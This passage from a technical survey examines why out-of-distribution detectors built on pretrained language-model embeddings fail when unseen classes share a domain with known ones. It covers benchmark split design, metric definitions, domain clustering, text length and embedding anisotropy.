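In Banking, in-scope accuracy is the same in both tests, so the fall in recall from 97.0% to 78.4% fairly measures how much harder the in-domain queries are. For credit cards, recall understates the difference, because Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of query, and catching 86.8% of the in-domain ones came with a drop of nearly 17 points in accuracy on known intents. More training data did not close the gap, as recall on BANKING77 with ten examples per intent was 79.1% for in-domain queries and 94.0% for out-of-domain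 ones.

Part of the difference in precision comes from unequal test sizes. Both Banking tests have 500 in-scope queries, but one has 350 in-domain queries to detect and the other has 1,000 out-of-domain queries. The percentages imply that the system wrongly rejected about 75 in-scope queries in each test. With 350 out-of-domain queries instead of 1,000, precision would have been about 82%, not 92.9%.

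To test whether shared keywords caused the remaining errors, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues masked the five words most often shared by each pair of confused intents. Most of the confusions persisted. One question about when to pay a water bill was reduced to "what day", "my water" and a few function words, but the classifier still labeled it a question about the bill's amount, with a confidence of 0.84. High confidence in any intent seems unjustified with so little of the question left, which points to a problem with the classifier as well as to the similarity of the intents.

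How hard an out-of-scope query is to detect also depends on which intents are known. When Larson and colleagues trained BERT on all 150 intents and used a confidence threshold, it caught 52.3% of the out-of-scope queries, with an in-scope accuracy of 96.2%. In the credit-card test with ten examples per intent, BERT caught 91.1% of the same queries, with an in-scope accuracy of 90.1%. The thresholds trade missed out-of-scope queries against in-scope errors differently, so the number of intents may not explain the whole gap. But a query about sports teams is further from ten credit-card intents than from 150 intents covering travel, cooking and small talk.

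### One label for tests of unequal difficulty

Baran and colleagues sorted OOD texts into near, far and distinct groups by how similar a person would find them to the ID texts. The ID texts were the HuffPost headlines from the seven known classes, which averaged 10 words. The table lists AUROCs for a fine-tuned RoBERTa with two scores, kNN distance and maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class.

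| Group | OOD texts | Average words | kNN | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Headlines from unseen classes | 10 | 0.801 | 0.742 |
| Near | Tweets on similar topics | 30 | 0.929 | 0.748 |
| Far | SST-2 film reviews | 10 | 0.964 | 0.842 |
| Far | Yelp reviews of businesses | 133 | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| Far | IMDB film reviews | 231 | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| Distinct | Texts in other languages | 19 | 0.996 | 0.951 |

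With kNN distance, the tweets are closer in difficulty to the far group than to the unseen headlines. Averaging the two near-OOD tests would give about 0.87, which represents neither result well. With MSP, the tweets and the headlines are almost equally hard, so even the order of difficulty depends on the detector.

Text length probably explains some of the other differences. SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews, but the SST-2 texts are as short as the headlines and were harder to detect than the IMDB reviews with either score. Baran and colleagues also suspect that length matters. It can't be the only factor, since the SST-2 sentences were still much easier to detect than headlines of the same length from unseen classes.

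Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. kNN distance detected these with an AUROC of only 0.676 when the words came from known categories, compared with 0.887 when they came from unseen ones. The detector was evidently reacting mainly to which words occurred, and much less to whether they made sense together. A hold-out split is therefore likely to be easier when its unseen classes have their own vocabulary.

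This may help to explain a second test in the same study. Baran and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts about one broad subject (computers, politics or sports) and used the other two as OOD. Although all the posts came from the same source, kNN distance reached AUROCs of 0.953 to 0.976. The subjects are further apart than many news categories, and the posts average more than 200 words, so each gives the detector far more evidence than a headline does. The study doesn't separate these two explanations.

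Zhang, Xiao and colleagues likewise group ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 as near-OOD. Their main score, a likelihood ratio computed with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had an FPR95 of 2.3% on ROSTD, 2.9% on SNIPS and 38.4% on CLINC150. Gangal and colleagues reported that ROSTD was harder than tests with held-out classes, but when Zhang, Xiao and colleagues re-ran Gangal and colleagues' method, ROSTD was easier than SNIPS (AUROC 0.981 against 0.955). Both findings may be right, because the two groups held out different SNIPS intents.

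### Ambiguous labels, single splits and tuned settings

Some texts labelled OOD belong to a known class. Only about 69% of the queries that Larson and colleagues collected with out-of-scope prompts were out of scope, and sorting them took expert knowledge of all 150 intents. If the other 31% had stayed in the OOD set, a perfect detector that scored them like other in-scope queries would have had an AUROC of 0.69 + 0.31/2, or about 0.85, and an FPR95 of about 29%.

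News Category probably has this problem too. Even after Baran and colleagues merged similar classes, their classifier assigned only 82.4% of known-class headlines to the correct class out of seven. A ten-word headline can often fit several sections of a website, so some of a detector's apparent errors may only reflect which section the editor chose.

Results also depend on which classes are missing. Liu and colleagues applied the same design to two CLINC150 domains. Cosine distance on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA accepted 20.0% of the unseen Banking requests but only 7.6% of the unseen Travel requests. SNIPS has seven intents, so there are 21 ways to hold out two, few enough to try them all. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested one and note that an earlier study did not specify its split. Gangal and colleagues averaged their SNIPS results over five random splits, which reduces the influence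 of any one split.

The number of missing classes also affects difficulty. Arora and colleagues started with the 40 largest news classes as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. The AUROC of the classifier's confidence rose as fewer classes remained known. Two papers can therefore both report results for "News Category" on problems of quite different difficulty.

Repeating the training with different random seeds does not measure this variation. Baran and colleagues trained each model five times, and the AUROC of kNN distance on unseen headlines had a standard deviation of just 0.002. But the same ten classes were left out every time, so the standard deviation does not measure how the AUROC would change if different classes were left out.

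Uppaal and colleagues mostly report single runs. They ran two dataset pairs three times each and found stable results, but neither pair was a same-domain test. On the news split, their main results give identical figures for two fine-tuning methods on every measure. This looks like a copying error, because their epoch-by-epoch results give an FPR95 of 48.9% for one method and 46.5% for the other. That difference, from one run, is too small to rank the methods.

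Tuning can leak information about the OOD texts into the detector. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues trained without out-of-scope examples but chose the threshold on a development set that contained them. In the in-domain tests, those examples came from the same held-out intents as the test queries. A deployed system would have no examples of the intents its developers did not anticipate, so its threshold would probably be worse.

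AUROC and FPR95 do not require a tuned threshold, but other settings can still be tuned on OOD results. Uppaal and colleagues chose the temperature for one of the fine-tuning methods they used based on OOD detection performance. On the news split, temperatures between 0.1 and 1 gave FPR95 values from 47.0% to 60.6% with kNN distance. Some of that range may be random variation between runs, which would make picking the best value even more misleading.

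### Which class counts as positive

On News Category, Uppaal and colleagues report an FPR95 of 84.5% and an AUROC of 0.816 for kNN distance on a frozen model. Arora and colleagues report a FAR95 of 88.5% and an AUROC of 0.602 for a score based on text probability. The two error rates are close but not directly comparable, because the papers split the classes differently and define the positive class differently. Uppaal and colleagues treat ID as positive, so their FPR95 measures how often OOD inputs are accepted as ID, while Arora and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FAR95 measures how often ID inputs are flagged as OOD.

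Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean −3 and standard deviation 2. The OOD scores are more spread out, as they might be if the OOD texts came from many classes. The detector's AUROC is then 0.91. The last column of the table gives its error rate under each paper's definition, assuming equal numbers of ID and OOD texts.

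| Paper | Name of the measure | Where the threshold lies | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | FPR95 | 95% of ID texts pass | Share of OOD texts that pass | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | FAR@95 | 95% of ID texts pass | Share of OOD texts that pass | 25% |
| Arora and colleagues | FAR95 | 95% of OOD texts fail | Share of ID texts that fail | 61% |
| Gangal and colleagues | FPR at 95% TPR | 95% of OOD texts fail | Share of failing texts that are ID | 39% |

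*BARLE* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses FAR95 in the other sense, for the share of OOD texts that pass. The definition in Gangal and colleagues, taken literally, gives a third quantity, one minus precision. Unlike the other two rates, it changes with the proportion of OOD texts in the test set.

Converting one rate into another requires the full distribution of scores. Uppaal and colleagues' rate and Arora and colleagues' rate would be equal if both sets of scores were normal with the same spread, but real scores may not meet those conditions. The choice of metric can also change which method ranks higher. On DBPedia, the classifier's confidence had the higher AUROC (0.888 against 0.754 for text probability), but text probability had the better FAR95.

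### What a sound test must report

A paper should list the known and unseen classes and explain the choice, so that others can reproduce the split and judge how similar the two groups are. It should repeat the experiment over several splits and report the variation between splits separately from the variation between training runs. If it uses several OOD sets, it should report a result for each, preferably next to a cross-domain result for the same ID data and detector.

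Average text lengths and the AUROC of a word-count classifier would show how much of the task a detector could solve without recognising new classes. If labels are ambiguous, people who know the classes can check a sample of the OOD texts and estimate how many belong to a known class. A paper should also disclose any OOD data that influenced the threshold or other settings, and no tuning data should come from the unseen test classes.

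Papers should report AUROC alongside any error rate at a fixed threshold, and state which texts the rate is computed on and which texts set the threshold. The precision of the error rate also depends on the number of test texts. The in-domain Banking test has 350 OOD texts, so an FPR95 of 50% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points even if the threshold is exact.

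## Why same-domain texts overlap in pretrained embeddings

Distance scores computed from a frozen model's embeddings separate in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts poorly when the two differ only in class. Uppaal and colleagues measured this by running the same detector on a News Category split and on eight pairs of different datasets. They used RoBERTa-base with its pretrained weights, took the first token's vector from the second-to-last layer, and scored texts by kNN and Mahalanobis distance.

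### A frozen RoBERTa on nine tests

| ID texts | OOD texts | kNN AUROC | kNN FPR95 | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | six other collections | 1.000 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| 20NewsGroups | IMDB | 0.988 | 1.9% | 0.990 | 1.2% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.967 | 21.0% | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| News Category, known classes | News Category, unseen classes | 0.816 | 84.5% | 0.550 | 93.9% |

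The six collections in the first row are film-review sentences (SST-2), News Category stories, out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, image captions (Multi30K), and two sets of sentences for testing logical inference (MNLI and RTE). The detector rejected practically all the texts in them.

News Category therefore appears in both the first row and the last. RoBERTa gives a sports story the same vector in both tests, and only the stored texts differ. The story is far from all the stored newsgroup posts, but when the stored texts are other HuffPost stories, it usually passes as known. The unseen classes include sports, travel, weddings and food, so they are not slight variants of the known ones.

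Text length probably helped in the easy tests. Chen and colleagues give an average of 289 tokens for 20NewsGroups, compared with 9 to 48 for five of the six collections in the first row. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens, and they are the only texts the detector sometimes misclassified as newsgroup posts. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the length gap between IMDB and SST-2 is about as large, and kNN distance still accepted 21.0% of the SST-2 sentences when IMDB was ID.

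To apply the last row, suppose a service receives 10,000 queries, 2% of them from unseen classes. At the 95% threshold, kNN distance would flag 31 of the 200 unseen queries (15.5%) and 490 of the 9,800 known ones (5%), so about one in 17 flagged queries would be from an unseen class. Mahalanobis distance would catch 12 unseen queries, hardly better than the 10 that random flagging would catch at the same rate.

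The kNN result looks better by AUROC than by FPR95. If the scores of known and unseen texts followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.816 would correspond to an FPR95 of about 65%, not the observed 84.5%. The 5% of known texts furthest from their nearest neighbours are further away than most unseen texts are from theirs. kNN distance therefore ranks the two groups moderately well overall but does poorly at the threshold a developer would normally set.

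Chen and colleagues tested a frozen RoBERTa-base on four more sets of unseen classes, using the first token's vector from the last layer.

| Dataset | kNN AUROC | kNN FPR95 | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Category, five known classes | 0.659 | 84.6% | 0.575 | 90.1% |
| AGNews, four known classes | 0.693 | 81.9% | 0.615 | 87.6% |
| CLINC150, 150 known intents | 0.828 | 70.7% | 0.827 | 73.3% |
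| ROSTD, 12 known intents | 0.969 | 18.5% | 0.952 | 31.3% |

Results on the two news collections confirm the overlap. ROSTD is much easier, perhaps because many of its OOD sentences differ from the known requests in form as well as intent. On News Category, the kNN FPR95 is almost identical to Uppaal and colleagues' result, but the AUROC is 0.659, compared with their 0.816. The two experiments used different class splits and layers, and possibly different numbers of neighbours, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference.

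### The angles between classes

Uppaal and colleagues also measured the layout of the embeddings. They define three quantities using cosine similarities and report them in degrees:

- *Dispersion* is the average angle between the mean embeddings of two known classes.
- *Compactness* is the average angle between a text and the mean of its own class.
- *ID–OOD separability* compares how far OOD and ID texts lie from the nearest class mean.

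Written with angles, the separability is

Sep = average over OOD texts of minⱼ ∠(z, μⱼ) − average over ID texts of minⱼ ∠(z, μⱼ),

where z is a text's embedding and μⱼ is the mean of class j.

On News Category, the pretrained model placed stories from unseen classes an average of 0.138 degrees further from the nearest class mean than stories from known classes. One epoch of ordinary fine-tuning increased this separability to 12.2 degrees.

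The table gives the other two measures for three datasets. The last column is a rough estimate of how much of the variation among known texts comes from differences between classes. For small angles, squared angles add approximately like variances. With many classes, the variance between classes is about half the squared angle between class means. For News Category, this is 3.1²/2 ≈ 5, compared with 9.2² ≈ 85 within classes. With two classes, as in IMDB, the factor is a quarter.

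| ID data | Angle between class means | Angle from a text to its class mean | Share of variation due to class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | 1.5° | 4.3° | about 6% |
| IMDB | 0.6° | 6.1° | about 0.3% |
| News Category | 3.1° | 9.2° | about 5% |

About 95% of the variation among known news stories is therefore unrelated to their class labels. Positive and negative film reviews differ even less, which makes sense because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

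Whether the news classes overlap depends on how the variation within each class is spread across the 768 dimensions, as well as on its size. The class means are 3.1 degrees apart, and texts lie about 9.2 degrees from their class mean. If that variation were spread evenly over all directions, the standard deviation in each would be 9.2/√768, or about 0.33 degrees. The means would then be nine standard deviations apart, and a classifier could separate the classes almost perfectly. If the same variation lay in only ten directions, the standard deviation in each would be about 2.9 degrees, and classes that differed within those directions would overlap heavily.

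The separability figure is ambiguous for the same reason. Moving a class 1.6 degrees at right angles to the existing variation would raise the typical distance from a class mean from 9.21 to about 9.35 degrees, roughly the increase that Uppaal and colleagues measured. If the variation is spread evenly across directions, 1.6 degrees is almost five standard deviations in any one of them. The angles explain why distance scores perform badly, but known and unseen stories could still differ clearly in some direction that the scores don't emphasise.

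### From predicting words to domain clusters

RoBERTa learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. In "I would like to ___ £50 to my sister", signs that the text is a message to a bank make "send" and "transfer" likely answers. The same signs help predict the missing word in "What is the ___ of my savings account?" Source, genre and broad topic affect the choice of words throughout a text, so encoding them improves many predictions.

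The difference between moving money and asking about a balance also affects some of the words in a message, so pretraining encourages the model to encode it. But the pretraining objective doesn't use the bank's list of classes, and it has no term that pulls messages with the same intent together or pushes messages with different intents apart.

The features that help prediction most may also dominate the embedding. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), a study of how language models transfer facts between languages, proposes that a feature dominates a model's representations if it is informative for the prediction task and easy to extract. This builds on earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, who showed that models learn features in descending order of the variance they explain. For example, a model learns to tell plants from animals before it learns to tell birds from fish. By analogy, a language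 model would separate banking from film more strongly than transfers from balance enquiries. This is an extrapolation, because the study examined the language a text is written in, not domains within English.

Domain clusters in pretrained embeddings are well documented. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged each sentence's token vectors from the model's last layer and grouped the 10,000 averaged vectors with a Gaussian mixture model, without using the source labels. They labelled each cluster with its most common source and measured purity, the share of sentences whose source matched their cluster's label. Random grouping into five clusters would give a purity slightly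 above 20%.

| Method | Purity with 5 clusters | Purity with 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 79.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-2 | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| word2vec | 53.7% | 73.4% |
| LDA | 24.3% | 30.8% |

Word2vec gives each word the same vector in every context, so its results suggest that vocabulary alone carries much of the information about a text's domain. LDA, a topic model, was trained only on the 10,000 sentences, which may explain its poor result.

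Aharoni and Goldberg computed these figures after reducing the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance. Without this step, purity with five clusters was 85.7% for BERT-base but 37.8% for GPT-2. Since discarding the low-variance directions helped GPT-2 so much, its domain information must lie largely in the high-variance ones, as expected if domain dominates the variance.

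Aharoni and Goldberg hypothesised that domains form clusters because texts from similar domains appear in similar contexts. Their experiment confirms the clusters but doesn't test this explanation. Testing it would require changing the pretraining data or objective. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) also found that the hidden states of several newer generative models grouped queries by domain, and that the separation remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning.

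In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) test more directly whether source information obscures topic. They pooled summaries of US congressional bills with newspaper articles, all labelled with the same 21 policy categories, and grouped the embeddings into 21 clusters. With MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, the clusters matched the policy categories with a purity of 0.346. They then applied a linear transformation that removes the information a linear classifier could use to identify the source, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Purity rose to 0.507, and it also rose for the other nine embedding models they tested.

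The embeddings therefore contained topic information from the start, but differences between sources partly obscured it. In another test, on Swiss court summaries in German and French, the direction with the most variance separated the two languages almost exactly. Fan and colleagues suggest one cause specific to sentence encoders. These models learn to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart, often in batches from a single source, so they may not learn to place texts from different sources close together.

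Texts from different sources can still overlap in embedding space. Chen and colleagues paired tweets with Wikipedia comments, both labelled for toxicity. Using kNN distance on frozen RoBERTa embeddings, the detector accepted 33.1% of OOD texts as in-distribution in one direction and 80.0% when the datasets swapped roles. The two datasets may overlap because both consist of informal comments.

### What varies inside a domain

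Domain clusters explain why a film review is far from every transfer request, but they can't fully explain why a balance question is close to those requests. When all the messages come from the same domain, the part of the embedding that encodes the domain is nearly the same for each message, so it adds little to the distances between them. The overlap must come from other features that vary more within the domain than the features that distinguish the classes.

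Length is one such feature. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, studied 20,000 comments from two political forums on Reddit. They cut each comment to its first 10 words and, separately, to its first 150, then compared the embeddings of different comments at each length. With DeBERTa, a pretrained model comparable to RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, although the comments were the same. The average cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, therefore fell by two thirds.

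This matters for a detector because customer messages are short and vary in length. A six-word transfer request may be further from its neighbours than a longer question about a balance, just because short texts scatter more. The effect depends on the model. It was also strong in BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, where similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612. In mpnet, another sentence encoder, similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

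Aharoni and Goldberg's clustering errors suggest that other features affect how sentences are grouped. The sentences assigned to the wrong cluster averaged 11.6 tokens, compared with 20.5 for the whole collection. The software manuals cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of which contained numbers. The subtitles cluster included 372 sentences from other sources, and 61% of these contained personal pronouns or question marks, compared with 40% of all sentences.

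Banking messages are full of amounts, dates, pronouns and question marks. If transfer requests are known and balance enquiries are unseen, a question mark might help a detector spot a balance enquiry. But customers can also phrase a transfer request as a question, such as "Can I send £50 to my sister?", and the question mark then makes a known request look more like an unseen one.

*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that French and English text embeddings spread out more when topic varied than when writing style varied. This suggests that unseen classes should be easier to detect when they introduce a new topic than when they introduce a new request about a familiar one.

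A theoretical result in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) leads to a similar prediction. The paper assumes that each document is a mixture of topics. It derives that each topic has a central point in the embedding space and that every document lies within the shape these points span. With three topics, the shape is a triangle. A class that introduces a fourth topic can fall outside the triangle, but a class that combines the same three topics in new proportions must lie inside it, possibly among the known texts. Applying this result to OOD detection is an inference, and real embeddings satisfy the assumption only approximately. The result still fits the banking example well, because balance questions and transfer requests both combine customers, accounts and money.

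The roughly 5% share for class comes from measured angles. The remaining 95% plausibly comes from length, phrasing and finer differences of subject, but this is unconfirmed. No experiment discussed here measures how much each of these features contributes to the overlap in the News Category split.

### Information that distance scores underuse

Embeddings that overlap under a distance score can still contain information about the missing classes. On News Category, kNN reached an AUROC of 0.816, well above chance. Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.550 on the same vectors, so its calculation lost most of the usable difference.

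It is unclear why kNN distance does so much better than Mahalanobis distance. News classes probably contain small groups of stories about the same events or subjects, and class means lose this structure while individual neighbours capture it. Mahalanobis distance also magnifies differences along directions with little variance, which may add noise. Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these explanations.

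Linear probing is another check. It trains a single classification layer on fixed embeddings, so the layer can only use information that the embeddings already contain in a simple form. Uppaal and colleagues report that a probe on 20NewsGroups was about 61% accurate after 100 passes through the training data. Guessing among the 20 classes would give about 5%, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 86%. The classes are therefore much easier to tell apart than the 1.5-degree angles between their means might suggest.

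This probe used a RoBERTa model that had continued its word-prediction training on the newsgroup posts, without their labels, rather than the original pretrained model. It also tests only whether the known classes differ from one another. Uppaal and colleagues list an accuracy of 5.3% for the original model, but that figure comes from a classification layer with random weights, so it is not evidence about the embeddings.

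Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, compared how well a probe and cosine similarity separate short film reviews by sentiment in eleven frozen sentence encoders. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a probe classified 91.3% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, but the average cosine similarity between two sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.029 higher than between two with opposite sentiments. Across all eleven encoders and two review collections, this difference ranged from 0.003 to 0.064.

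Moghadasi also found that 2.4% to 6.7% of the embeddings' variance lay along the line between the positive and negative means in the four encoders reported. This is similar to the rough estimates above for news and newsgroup classes. Moghadasi describes the attribute as "dilute, not hidden", which also fits the new class in the earlier 768-dimension example.

To test this, Moghadasi trained a small network on top of the frozen embeddings using 4,000 labelled sentences. The network raised the share of variance along the sentiment direction to at least 85.5%. Qwen3-Embedding-4B's score rose from 64.3 to 90.3 out of 100 on a retrieval test that ranked sentences by similarity and gave credit for matching sentiment. The network's only input was the embeddings, so the sentiment information must have been in them already.

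An OOD detector can't use this fix directly, because the network learned from examples of both sentiments. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that selecting the most discriminative dimensions is difficult without OOD data.

The embedder also has no indication of which attribute matters. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) gives the example of a news article about a business deal in Japan. Sorting by topic should place it near other business stories, while sorting by country should place it near other Japanese stories. An embedder trained without instructions gives the article the same vector in both cases. Another test measured whether embedders placed a customer message closer to one with the same emotion or one with the same intent, depending on which attribute was requested. An embedder trained without instructions matched the request in only about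 half of the cases, while Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained with instructions, matched it in nearly all. An instruction to compare intents might therefore help separate transfers from balance questions, but this test did not involve unseen classes.

How a detector extracts the vector also affects its error rate. When Chen and colleagues replaced the first token's vector with the average of all the token vectors in the last layer, the mean Mahalanobis FPR95 on their four tests with unseen classes fell from 70.7% to 56.4%. Averaging the vectors of the first and last layers lowered it to 47.5%. On their background-shift tests, the same changes raised the mean FPR95 from 29.9% to about 36%.

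One possible reason for the overlap is that RoBERTa's pretraining, unlike BERT's, includes no task that uses the first token's vector to represent the whole text. Uppaal and colleagues compared the first token's vector with an average of the token vectors, but only on cross-domain pairs, where both gave nearly perfect detection. Part of the overlap they found on News Category may therefore come from the choice of vector.

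### Why plots can mislead

Papers often illustrate overlap with a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, but such a plot can make detection look harder than it is. Chen and colleagues plot ROSTD embeddings before fine-tuning and write that known and OOD requests "show a significant overlap." On the same dataset, frozen embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.952 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.969 with kNN distance, which means that both methods ranked the OOD request as more anomalous than the known one in more than 95% of pairs.

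The plot uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep each point's neighbours close when reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. It can't preserve all the distances, and the plot can change with the method's settings. Two groups that overlap in the plot may be separate in the original space, and the gaps between clusters don't reliably show how far apart they are.

PCA plots have a different weakness, which is that they show only the two directions with the most variance. In the two sentence encoders that Liu and Shu examined, the first direction held just 3% to 4% of the variance, so a two-direction plot would leave out at least 92% of it. In DeBERTa, the first direction held 32%, but position along it partly reflects text length. If a missing class differs from the known ones mainly along a low-variance direction, a PCA plot will show complete overlap even if a classifier could separate them.

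Plots can also make detection look easier than it is. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) used t-SNE to plot a language model's hidden states for exam questions in 14 high-school subjects. Each subject formed a distinct cluster. The questions all come from one benchmark, so the plot suggests that broad subjects can separate even when the source stays the same. But it does not show how many questions from a held-out subject would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of questions from known subjects. Measuring that would require a class hold-out split, scored on the full vectors.

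## Narrow-cone geometry and model size as explanations

RoBERTa may detect unseen classes poorly because its embedding space is badly shaped or because the model is small. Liu and colleagues offer evidence for both explanations. They tested frozen LLaMA models roughly 20 to 180 times as large as RoBERTa-large, and the largest detected unseen intents best. They also argue that distance scores work well on LLaMA because its embeddings, unlike RoBERTa's, are not concentrated in a narrow cone.

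### Measuring the cone

Embeddings are anisotropic when they point in similar directions from the origin, whatever the texts mean. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between different words or texts:

A = average of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j.

A is close to 0 when the embeddings' directions are spread evenly and 1 when they all point the same way. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, computed A from 1,000 randomly chosen words in each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Every layer above the input was anisotropic. In GPT-2, A was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

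In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found that a translation model's fixed word vectors lie in a narrow cone. They traced this to the training objective, which at each step pulls the correct next word's vector towards the model's hidden state and pushes all other words' vectors away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its vector away, and the vectors of rare words all drift in much the same direction. Adding a penalty on the average cosine similarity between word vectors improved translation quality by about one point on the standard BLEU scale.

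This explanation concerns the vocabulary table, while OOD detectors use vectors computed from whole texts. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) instead links the cone to self-attention, which combines information from different tokens. It also reports high average similarities for transformers that process other kinds of data.

A high average can have a very simple cause. Write each embedding as z = m + e, where m is the mean of all the embeddings and e is the text's own deviation from it. If s² is the average squared length of the deviations, then approximately

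A ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²).

An average of 0.999 means that the shared vector m is about 32 times as long as a typical deviation. Subtracting m from every embedding reduces A to about 0 without changing the distance between any two texts. *IsoScore* (2021) and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) both criticize the measure because it depends on where the mean lies and not on how the data are spread around it.

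The measure also depends on how the vectors are pooled. Averaging a text's token vectors leaves m unchanged but shrinks the deviations from it, so A rises. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites a value of about 0.99 for averaged BERT embeddings, whereas *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found at most 0.51 for single tokens in any layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel also calculated how much each dimension contributes to the average. In RoBERTa's last layer, where A was 0.745, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 66% and another 26%. In one layer of XLNet, another pretrained model, a single dimension contributed more than 99%. These dimensions had means far from zero and were highly sensitive to full stops and to a token's position in the text.

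These dimensions were large and also varied a lot. Had they been large but constant, they would have been harmless, because they would have raised every similarity by about the same amount. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three from RoBERTa's last layer and recomputed the similarities, the new values explained only 30% of the variance in the old ones, so the original similarities had depended mostly on a few dimensions. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning in almost every layer.

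### Frozen LLaMA models on unseen intents

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over five runs, for frozen models on CLINC150's Banking and Travel domains, with half of each domain's intents known.

| Model | Banking, cosine AUROC | Banking, cosine FPR95 | Banking, Mahalanobis AUROC | Travel, cosine AUROC | Travel, cosine FPR95 | Travel, Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
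| LLaMA-7B | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.896 | 0.887 | 73.8% | 0.895 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.903 | 51.4% | 0.905 | 0.922 | 73.0% | 0.942 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.910 | 42.4% | 0.895 | 0.928 | 52.3% | 0.926 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.951 | 0.976 | 7.6% | 0.959 |

When the OOD texts came from other datasets, both distance scores reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. Model size therefore mattered mainly for same-domain shift.

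Liu and colleagues then measured the anisotropy of two of the models. RoBERTa-large's average cosine similarity was 0.999 on Banking requests, on Travel requests, and on the whole of CLINC150. LLaMA-7B's was 0.553 on Banking, 0.531 on Travel, and 0.473 on the whole of CLINC150. LLaMA-7B's average is higher within a single domain than across the collection, as one would expect if its embeddings encode the domain.

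### The case for the cone

Liu and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's cone makes texts hard to tell apart by cosine distance, and that LLaMA avoids the problem. Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest how the problem could arise. If a handful of dimensions that track punctuation and position determine the cosine similarity, a detector that uses it will give nearly the same score to a customer's question about a balance as to one about a bill.

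One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons fits this account well. They used film-review sentences from SST-2 as ID and other datasets as OOD. On frozen RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings lie in a narrow cone, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.971 for Mahalanobis distance. On LLaMA-7B, which lacks the narrow cone, the two were practically equal, at 0.990 and 0.991.

They also found that RoBERTa mistook most requests from the unseen "bill balance" intent for the known "bank balance" intent, including "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually got these right, though it still failed on some that used the word "balance". The two intents share a domain and much of their vocabulary, so a detector would make this kind of mistake if its distances carried little information about meaning. Later work on intent detection, such as *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for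 Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (2024), has adopted the explanation.

The errors are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from models that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the known intents, while the anisotropy values describe the models before fine-tuning. Their paper also reports a counterexample. With newsgroup posts as ID, cosine distance on the same frozen RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of 0.998, equal to Mahalanobis distance and to LLaMA-7B. Cosine distance can evidently work despite a narrow cone when the texts differ enough.

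Geometry explains why. When m is much longer than the deviations, the cosine distance between two texts is approximately

1 − cos(z₁, z₂) ≈ ‖d‖² / (2‖m‖²),

where d is the part of z₁ − z₂ at right angles to m. A longer m shrinks all the distances by about the same factor and leaves their order almost unchanged. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so a similarity of 0.999 between unrelated texts need not harm either. *Lost in State Space* points out that the angles between embeddings are about ten times smaller at an average similarity of 0.9999 than at 0.99, and argues that this hurts measures based on angles. For a detector that sets its threshold on the same shrunken scale, the main danger is rounding. Numbers stored with 16 bits are about 0.0005 apart just below 1, which is too coarse to separate similarities of 0.9998 and 0.9999.

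### What Mahalanobis distance rules out

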